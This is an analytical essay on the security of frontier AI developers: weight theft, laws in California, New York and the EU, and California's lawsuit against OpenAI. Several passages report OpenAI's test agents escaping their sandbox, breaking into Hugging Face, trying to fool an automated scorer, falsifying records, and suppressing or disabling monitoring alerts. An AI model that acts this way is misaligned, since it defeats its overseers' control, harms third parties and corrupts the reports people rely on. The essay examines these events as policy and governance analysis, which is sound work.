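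The study is more useful for explaining why the frameworks are hard to enforce. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions, and several judge their own risk relative to their competitors'. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Stelling and colleagues worry that such comparisons could let standards fall across the industry. They also found that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

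### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

The International AI Safety Report 2026 reported no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. That still seems to be true a year later. None of the companies involved in the 2026 incidents has reported that an outsider copied its weights, and there seems to be no public evidence that one did.

This is compatible with RAND's count of one or arguably two leaks of leading models. RAND cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Weights can leak, but these cases are little evidence of whether a spy could take them from a company trying to keep them secret.

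The lack of a confirmed theft is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of RAND's experts say that most well-resourced state operations stay secret. If only one theft in ten became public, there would be about a 73% chance that three thefts had all stayed secret. A state could run a copied model on its own computers, and the developer might never notice. The lack of a confirmed theft is better evidence against theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom.

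### Hiring from intelligence agencies

Developers are now recruiting people with espionage experience. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published on 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes a former head of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

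Anthropic has also told investors that people using false identities have applied to work there, and that it expects more to do so. According to Constantin, the company warned in the same filing that foreign states and competitors could pressure its employees. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in such a filing, but Anthropic said the false applications had already happened.

These hires fit RAND's advice for SL4, which includes an advanced insider-threat programme and a security team with experience of intelligence agencies. They suggest that Anthropic's practice goes further than its written standard, because its new staff are looking for some of the people it excluded from the threats covered by ASL-3 in 2025. That is encouraging, but a company can quietly cut back a practice it never promised to keep. The Financial Times relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the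 companies' plans, and readers can't tell from the reported measures how often a spy would get past them.

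## Who can make a developer meet a security standard

A developer's managers can drop its security measures whenever they want, unless someone outside the company can require them. California and the European Union have laws related to developers' security, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's attorney general is also suing OpenAI over how it tests its models. Customers, investors and independent researchers can put pressure on a developer too, but they mostly depend on what it agrees to show them.

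### What California's law requires

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including protecting "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't define "unreleased", but the term presumably covers any model the company hasn't offered for download, including models that customers use over the internet.

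The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could in principle comply by describing and faithfully following measures that would stop only amateurs. It also has no security clause for websites, employee accounts, suppliers or training methods. Test environments are the peripheral systems it comes closest to covering, because the framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

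*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but not to hire any. A company may also remove details from its published framework to protect its cybersecurity. This is sensible because a full list of defences would help an attacker, but it also prevents readers from judging how good the defences are.

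A company that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

A cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less, because the state enforces whatever the company has promised. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations to the industry. It gave other reasons for the change, and no public evidence links it to the law.

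### Why the reporting rule missed the July incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

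Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. California's AI law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but only in its clause on deception. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation.

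The deception clause might have applied, but the case for it is weak. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer and falsified some records, but they made little effort to hide from people. The attorney general would also have to show that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

A later disclosure fits the clause better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the state's lawsuit, as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI also filed a report with the state, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year, starting in 2027.

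The gap for stolen weights is probably more serious than the gap for escaped models. If a spy copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the company would have no duty under this rule to tell the state until somebody was hurt. The same act's whistleblower section defines an incident more broadly, to include weight theft that leads to property damage, but the purpose of that definition is to help determine which employees the law protects.

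Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong but that the work isn't finished because AI keeps changing.

### What the European code adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give those models, and the physical infrastructure behind them, adequate cybersecurity. The act leaves "adequate" vague, but a code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Signing the code is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined.

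The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires each signatory to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This is almost exactly RAND's third class of attacker, so the code in effect requires something like SL3. If the FAR.AI speaker was right that most developers were only finishing SL2, some signatories may have had trouble meeting this requirement. The code doesn't name states as attackers, but signatories must add any "other expected threat actors".

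Signatories must also protect against insider threats, which the code defines to include AI models. The measures it lists include sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out. The drafters had therefore anticipated some of the danger a year before OpenAI's agents left their sandbox in pursuit of a test score, though the drafters were thinking mainly of stolen weights and sabotage.

The code covers more of a developer's ordinary systems than SB 53 does. It includes rules on regular software updates, a second login step, zero trust, background checks on contractors who might reach unreleased weights, and intrusion detection on all networks and devices. Signatories must also give outsiders a secure way to report security problems. Many of the companies with leaks in Wiz's survey seemed to lack one. The rules on updates and zero trust could have stopped Hacktron twice if they had been applied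 to OpenAI's help forum.

But all these measures are meant to prevent the theft, unauthorised release or unauthorised use of models, so a developer could argue that they don't cover a website tool with no route to a model. A developer can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It needs independent security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and apparently it judges that itself.

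The security commitment no longer covers a model once anyone can download a more capable one. AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, so a new model could lose coverage within a year. The exemption makes sense for the weights, which are hardly worth stealing by then. It affects the company's wider security less than it might seem to, because the newest models, which are still covered, usually run on the same networks.

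The EU's AI Office can see much more than California can. By the time a model goes on sale, the office must have access to a report that describes the developer's security goal, the measures taken and how they compare with guidance such as RAND's. The developer can't redact the office's copy except where national security law requires it. Officials can use the report to ask informed questions, but reading it is a much weaker check than trying to get past the defences it describes.

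A signatory must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

The two reporting rules would treat some typical incidents quite differently.

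| Event | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days |
| A model under test breaks into another company, and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Report within five days if the breach is serious |
| An outsider gets in through a forum and reads a developer's code | No report | Depends on whether an AI model was involved, and whose |
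| A developer leaves unpublished documents in public storage | No report | No report |

Under the code, a signatory's duty to report depends on whether its own model was involved. In the forum case, Hacktron used Claude to break into OpenAI. If that had been a serious criminal attack, the code would have required Anthropic, but perhaps not OpenAI, to report it.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the act's rules on general-purpose models. This is a much larger penalty than California's $1 million. However, the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start only on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. No fine for poor security seems to have been made public so far.

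### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The act will require large developers to publish frameworks, follow them and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. CIO Dive reports that when Hochul signed the original version, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for those reports, compared with the 15 days California allows.

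BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. As in California, private citizens can't sue under the act. The state's attorney general enforces it, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version of the act as closer to California's law, SB 53, with some of the same definitions. The act also gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, which may be the most important difference for security. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to require, say, a minimum standard for test environments, whereas the New York office might be able to respond to an incident within months. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains separate sections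 on rulemaking and on the disclosures that large developers must make, but how much the act changes in practice will depend on the office's rules.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws much older than SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which covers deceptive business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is something that endangers or interferes with a whole community, such as pollution.

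Bonta alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. He says the company knew how dangerous its models were, but its test environment had flaws and its staff missed or ignored signs that agents were getting out. He also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies.

California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) reports that the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to the complaint. Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the rest and says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

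The number is hard to interpret without those details. A loss of control might mean that an agent took over a stranger's server, or that it opened a forbidden web page. Bonta describes some serious cases, including attacks on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, but these don't show what the typical case was like. If most of the 80 were trivial, OpenAI could help itself by publishing a list.

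OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent report and the company's stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office.

Pusateri is right that other developers' models also broke into real systems during tests. But in the known cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta, somebody had left an internet connection open, whereas OpenAI's models defeated its controls after weeks of warning signs. A problem can also be a nuisance even if it is common across an industry. OpenAI's openness after the attack is a better argument, since the company published much more than the law required. It answers the claim about safety less well, because that claim concerns what the company did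 before the attack.

The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct at issue. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing for its investigation. The total could be far larger if a court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement.

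The court order would matter more than the money, because a judge could require specific protections for test environments and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it ignored them. No other source of pressure currently comes as close to imposing a detailed standard on a peripheral system. But the case could take years or settle, and nobody has yet proved the allegations. The nuisance claim also depends on danger to the public, so it would be poorly suited to a case against a developer that lost only its own secrets.

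### Federal reviews and the bills in Congress

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In June, the Commerce Department had also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

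The public doesn't know whether the reviewers ask about a developer's own security. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration would not release details of the framework. The government could easily make secure storage of the weights a condition of approval, but there is no public evidence that it has.

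Reviews before release would come too late for some dangers. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during internal testing. A thief can also copy a model's weights as soon as training ends, or earlier.

In June the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its best models, which shows how much power it already has. Neither California nor the EU has made a company do this. But officials were worried about who could use the models, not about how well Anthropic guarded its systems.

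*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

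All three concentrate on dangerous models, so it is less clear how far any of them would set minimum security standards for a developer's networks, accounts or suppliers. The SAFE AI Act would probably do the most for security, though indirectly. An evaluator working inside a company could notice shared credentials or ignored alerts that never appear in a published framework. Liability would also give developers a financial reason to secure their test environments, since the draft seems intended to protect third parties like Hugging Face. Liability would do little about stolen secrets, because the main victim is the developer. Even if Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

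### Bounties, reviewers, customers and investors

Bug bounties get outsiders to attack a developer's real systems, which none of the laws guarantees. But the developer decides which systems are in scope and how much to pay for a flaw. OpenAI paid Hacktron for the weakness in OpenAI's own login, but not for the flaw in the forum software that let the researchers in. Bounties also work badly for test environments, because outside researchers normally can't reach them. Under the EU code, developers should offer bounties on public-facing systems, but only "as appropriate".

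Outside reviewers can see information that isn't available to bounty hunters. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

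After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This was the most useful finding for security, and it is good evidence that published documents can give readers too favourable an impression. Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR the examples. But METR was assessing whether models might misbehave. It didn't test whether a criminal could get into Anthropic's network, and it couldn't order the company to fix anything.

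Customers can act faster than regulators. Meta suspended its work with Mercor soon after Mercor was breached, without having to prove anything in court. A large customer can do the same to an AI developer, or refuse to sign a contract unless the developer provides audit reports and promises prompt notice of any breach. These contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. Customers care most about their own data and keeping the service running, so a bank, for example, has little reason to pay extra to protect a developer's training methods from a rival.

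Developers have the same power over their own suppliers. OpenAI, for example, plans to recommend security controls to outside testers, and could instead require those controls in their contracts. It could also ask for proof that the controls work before it sends testers a model with reduced safeguards.

Investors get information that safety laws don't require companies to disclose. US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its main risks and not to mislead buyers. The public learned from Anthropic's warning to investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities. Such a warning describes the threat but not the company's defences. It can even protect a company that does nothing about the threat, because investors who were warned will find it harder to complain later.

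In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, also required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. OpenAI's executives judged that the forum intrusion in early 2023 wasn't worth announcing, and they might have reached the same conclusion under this rule.

### Binding duties, promises and outside tests

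Binding rules mostly require a developer to describe its security and report certain failures. Tests in which outsiders try to break in are voluntary, and the developer sets their limits. SB 53 falls between binding and voluntary, because the state can enforce the framework but the developer writes it.

| Source of pressure | Is it binding? | Does it reach peripheral systems? | Does anyone outside test the security? |
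|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but the company writes its own standard | Barely | Not routinely |
| EU AI Act and code | The act is; signing the code is optional | Partly, through rules on logins, updates and sandboxes | Officials read reports; independent reviews are conditional |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Depends partly on future rules | Not yet known |
| California's lawsuit | Only if the state wins or OpenAI settles | Yes, test environments | A court may examine the evidence |
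| Federal reviews before release | Officially voluntary | Not publicly known | The government examines models; it may not examine networks |
| Bills in Congress | Not yet law | Unclear | Government evaluators, under the SAFE AI Act |
| Developers' own frameworks | Promises, partly enforceable under SB 53 | Varies by company | Auditors check general controls |
| Bug bounties | No | Yes, if the developer includes them | Yes |
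| METR's review of Anthropic | No | Only through internal monitoring | It examined evidence but didn't attack systems |
| Customers' contracts | Yes, between the parties | Depends on the contract | Usually through audit reports |
| Disclosure to investors | Yes | Only if a problem could affect investors | No |

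## Should security match the warnings?

No rule now in force specifies in detail how well a frontier developer must protect itself, so anyone who thinks developers do too little must argue for a higher standard. One argument starts from the developers' own warnings.

1. Developers say that their models give attackers serious new abilities.
2. If so, developers must expect attackers who have those abilities.
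3. Whoever creates or holds something dangerous owes protection in proportion to the danger.
4. Developers' present security falls short of that.
5. Weak peripheral systems are part of the shortfall.

Therefore governments, customers and investors should hold developers to a higher level of security than they do now.

The argument starts from developers' warnings, but the rest of it holds only if those warnings are true. If a company labels its drums "deadly poison" and stores them behind a garden fence, either the fence is too weak or the label is wrong.

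### Are the warnings marketing?

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for Claude Mythos, the model it had restricted because of its hacking ability. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers a $100 million shelter, but only to customers it chooses. He also suggested that fear is an effective way to justify leaving AI in the hands of a few people who consider themselves trustworthy.

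Altman said that there would be "legitimate safety concerns", and he has warned about AI himself for years. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Four months after he criticised Anthropic, OpenAI delayed its own model, Astra, because of its hacking ability.

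The charge is therefore mostly about motive, and a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Rival AI companies now give much the same warning. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with more than 100 other signatories. Many of the others sell security products and also benefit from alarm, but Citi, General Motors and Visa mostly buy them. The best evidence comes from people with nothing to sell, such as the government testers at AISI, and from the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have wanted as publicity.

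Some doubt about the size of the danger is still reasonable. David Lindner, the security chief who thought a Mythos leak was bound to happen, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he wasn't sure how much of the danger was hype, but he thought defenders now had less time.

The possibility that a warning is exaggerated weakens the duty to protect a model, but less than one might expect. Suppose a stolen model would do $10 billion of harm if the developer's warning is accurate and $100 million if it is exaggerated. Someone who thinks the warning has only a 20% chance of being accurate should expect harm of 0.2 × $10 billion + 0.8 × $100 million, or about $2.1 billion. That is about a fifth of the harm the developer warned of, but about 20 times the harm to expect if the warning were certainly exaggerated.

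Outsiders have to guess at that 20%, but the developer has tested the model and knows much more. If it knows that its warning is inflated, it should correct the warning publicly. It can't reasonably give regulators and customers the frightening estimate, then use a milder one to set its own security budget.

### Attackers with someone else's model

Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes that the Hugging Face incident gave an early look at what a typical attacker will be able to do in the coming months. If he believes that, OpenAI itself has to plan for such attackers.

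A developer that keeps its most dangerous models away from attackers can still be attacked with another developer's model. Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI with Anthropic's model, and anyone can download an open-weight one. Brockman expected an open-weight model due at the end of August to make the threat significantly worse. His post links to the model without naming it, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identifies it as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. In September, OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* described agents as already able to run long attacks with open-weight models.

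Open models also catch up in less time than many security projects take. Suppose a developer needs a year to rebuild its login system. If AISI is right that open models are four to seven months behind, the developer has to start five to eight months before it releases a new model, or attackers will have an open equivalent before the work is finished.

A developer that chooses not to train a strong cyber model would still face attackers who use one, as would a bank or a hospital. This makes it harder to argue that developers owe better security simply because they built the attackers' tools, since someone else may have built them. But developers differ from banks in what they have to protect, and they know months before anyone else what attackers will soon be able to do.

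### What a developer owes, and the cost in speed

Most people accept that greater dangers call for stronger precautions. A laboratory that keeps smallpox needs better locks than one that keeps yeast, partly because a leak would harm people who had no say in taking the risk. OpenAI accepts a version of this principle for itself. It wrote in August 2026 that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead of those risks".

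The American judge Learned Hand proposed a more exact rule in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. An owner is at fault for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm it would do. If a stolen model would do $10 billion of harm and the chance of theft is 1% a year, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A developer would then be at fault for skipping a measure that halves the chance of theft if it cost less than $50 million a year, but not if it cost $200 million.

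Nobody knows these figures for a real model, and many people would demand more precaution than Hand's rule does when the harm is deaths rather than lost money. But the rule is useful here because its definition of the duty already takes cost into account. Someone who objects that security is expensive hasn't refuted the principle and still has to show that a particular measure costs more than it saves.

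Some measures are expensive and delay research. OpenAI says that securing its research environments after July brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August many of its research jobs were still on hold until they met the new requirements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) relays other concerns from a Reuters investigation. Extra controls take engineers' time and could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. The companies' relative openness also helps them recruit and encourages creative work, and researchers who can't read one another's code may have fewer ideas.

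Security can cost a developer more than it costs society as a whole, however. If OpenAI releases a model a month late, some customers will spend that month's money with Anthropic or Google. OpenAI loses the revenue, but the customers still get a model. Hand's rule is meant to weigh real losses, so a developer that counts all its lost sales overstates the cost of security.

The objection about less careful rivals is more serious, because the public would bear the loss. If a careful developer slows down, a careless one may reach the most dangerous abilities first. Whether this outweighs the benefit of security depends partly on how far ahead the careful developer is. Suppose it leads by six months, and better security slows it by 10%, or 1.2 months a year. Suppose also that the security cuts the yearly chance that the rival steals its best model, and so erases the whole lead, from 30% to 5%.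 That saves an average of 1.5 months of lead a year, slightly more than the 1.2 months lost to slower work. If the lead were only two months, the security would save half a month a year, less than half of what is lost.

So the objection is strongest when developers are nearly level, which may well be the case now. Even then, the calculation considers only the lead over one rival and leaves out the harm that criminals could do with the same stolen model. It also assumes that the leading developer is the careful one, but a company that drops its security to stay ahead has a weaker claim to being careful.

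A rule that applies to every developer would remove much of the problem, because nobody would fall behind by following it. OpenAI supports this in principle. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) argued that governments should require frontier developers, among others, to secure the systems they control. A national rule wouldn't bind developers abroad, so some of the race objection remains.

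The easiest security measures hardly slow researchers down. Isolating test runs does, but changing the default setting on a website tool or making a forum's login tokens work only on that forum doesn't.

### The staff warnings at OpenAI

Most of the evidence that security falls short is about OpenAI. On 3 November 2026, Reuters reported that employees had been raising security concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The report, which AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relies on five people familiar with the matter.

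According to these people, employees told OpenAI's top leaders and its board that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily learn sensitive things about the company's technology. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, and much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The sources also said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal test environments. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

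Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part of a New York Times report from September. According to the report, two employees emailed executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said no new security measures followed.

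The Times saw the messages, so this account doesn't rest only on memory, and the employees had warned about what later failed. It's still fair to make some allowance for hindsight, because staff at a large company send many warnings, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others its executives overruled without harm.

OpenAI disputes the general picture. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The company says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its internal tools now get regular security reviews. These answers are relevant, but they mostly describe present practice, while the employees were complaining about earlier years.

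The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI treats outsiders' warnings. Independent researchers told the Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of security flaws. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) quotes another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the company acts on such reports immediately. Both could be right about different reports, and Hacktron did get a fix within about 14 hours. Pusateri also conceded that OpenAI needed to improve its security work faster.

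OpenAI's own figures support the employees to some extent. In the months after the attack, the company declared an internal "code red" and had more than 250 people search for and fix flaws across more than 100 service areas. The effort took priority over everything except critical business operations. On the first day, teams closed 53 problems they had rated urgent or high priority. At least some of those problems had probably gone unfixed because nobody had attended to them, not because they were hard to fix. Later checks found that some approved fixes had not reached all the systems that needed them, the same kind of gap that had left OpenAI's forum exposed.

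The figure of 53 is hard to compare because OpenAI hasn't published the total number of flaws and other developers haven't published similar counts. A company that never looked for flaws would have none to report, so OpenAI's openness may make it look worse than its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its approach to safety, told the Times that OpenAI had handled security badly but that other AI companies weren't much better.

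There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's security fell short of the danger in the first half of 2026. The company in effect agreed by holding back research that didn't meet its new requirements. It is less clear whether its security still falls short in December, because it has changed a great deal. There is less evidence about other developers, though their test environments and contractors also failed that year.

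### Can the leaders slow down?

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He added that speed matters more to them than security, even security against the country's greatest adversaries.

The word "can't" matters because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If competition really left developers no choice, it would make little sense to blame any one of them, and only an outside rule could help. But developers who could slow down and would rather not still have that duty.

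OpenAI's behaviour since July suggests that developers can put more effort into security and still compete. A Reuters source said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August. OpenAI later said that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in its security sprint, which is presumably the same effort. It also stopped part of its training for two weeks, and by the end of September it had paused the release of GPT-6.1, according to 杨. OpenAI remained one of the leading developers throughout.

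How much speed OpenAI gave up depends on how long the engineers were away, which the company doesn't seem to have said. Losing a quarter of them for one month would take about 2% of the group's working year, while losing them permanently would take 25% of every year.

But all of this happened after the attack on Hugging Face, and the employees' emails came before it. DePue seems to have been wrong about what leaders are able to do, but right about what they had been choosing. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security similarly told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very quickly over four years and cared more about beating competitors than strengthening its own systems.

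It is too early to say whether the choice has changed for good. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* acknowledges that the August slowdown was real. But it also reports that senior people inside the teams that ship products now judge whether a model has become too dangerous, a job that used to belong to a named team. OpenAI hasn't said who these people are. In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relayed an Axios report that staff at both companies accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety. A developer that slows down only after somebody else is attacked is not yet matching its protection to the danger, which existed before the attack.

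### Lapses that exposed no weights

A developer can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that nobody is known to have obtained its model weights. Security staff have limited time, so a company may be right to guard its models more closely than its website. On this view, leaked drafts and outdated forum software show only that the company didn't waste effort on things that hardly matter.

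Carelessness in peripheral systems is some evidence of carelessness elsewhere, as one reply claims, but the evidence is weak. Suppose half of all developers have weak core security, and that in a given year 80% of them have a public lapse in a peripheral system, compared with 50% of developers with strong core security. A lapse would then raise the chance that a developer's core security is weak from 50% to about 62%, which would justify asking questions but prove little.

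A better reply is that attackers can use some peripheral systems to reach more sensitive ones. The clearest case is Hacktron's route from the help forum to OpenAI's main code repository. OpenAI says only that "much" of its most sensitive work is elsewhere, so some of it may be there. This reply applies fully to the forum but barely at all to Anthropic's website tool, which isn't known to have given access to any other system.

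Security failures in peripheral systems can also cause harm without leading to the core. An attack on another company started from OpenAI's test environment, and outsiders used Mythos through a contractor's login without copying the model. Independent researchers told the Times they had found flaws that would let them read ChatGPT users' chat logs. Such flaws could expose people's medical questions even if the weights were safe.

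### The danger of theft and the strength of attackers

"Security should match the warnings" can mean that protection should match the harm that would follow if someone took the model, or that it should match the attackers who are likely to try. In Hand's rule, what a thief could do with the model determines the size of the harm, and the attackers' strength affects its probability. Either can change without the other, as a few hypothetical cases show.

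**An equally capable model is public.** Suppose a developer keeps a model with strong cyber skills private, and a rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable one. A thief would gain very little from stealing the private model, but attackers everywhere would be stronger. The figures below are based on the assumption that the published model doubles attackers' chance of success against the developer.

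| | Harm if taken | Yearly chance | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, before | $10 billion | 1% | $100 million |
| Weights, after | $100 million | 2% | $2 million |
| Customer data, before | $500 million | 2% | $10 million |
| Customer data, after | $500 million | 4% | $20 million |

Multiplying the danger of theft by the threat from attackers suggests that a developer should spend less on protecting these weights and more on protecting its customers' data. Considering only one factor would lead it to loosen or tighten security everywhere. The developer should check that the public model is equal to its own, because two models with the same score on a hacking test can differ in their biology abilities. A stolen model may also reveal something about how to train the next one.

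Ten full-time security staff would be a quarter of the workforce at a company of 40 people, but only 0.25% at a company of 4,000. Laws with a revenue threshold, such as California's, require less of small companies. But if the small company trained a model as dangerous as OpenAI's, the theft of that model could do just as much harm, and attackers would probably find the small company easier to steal from.

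The principle therefore has to apply in full, so some companies shouldn't hold such a model on their own. They could keep the weights with a cloud provider that has strong security, share a protected facility with other developers, or choose not to develop the dangerous ability. This requirement gives large developers an advantage, which may lead them to welcome strict rules. Publicly funding shared facilities would be a better remedy than lowering the standard.

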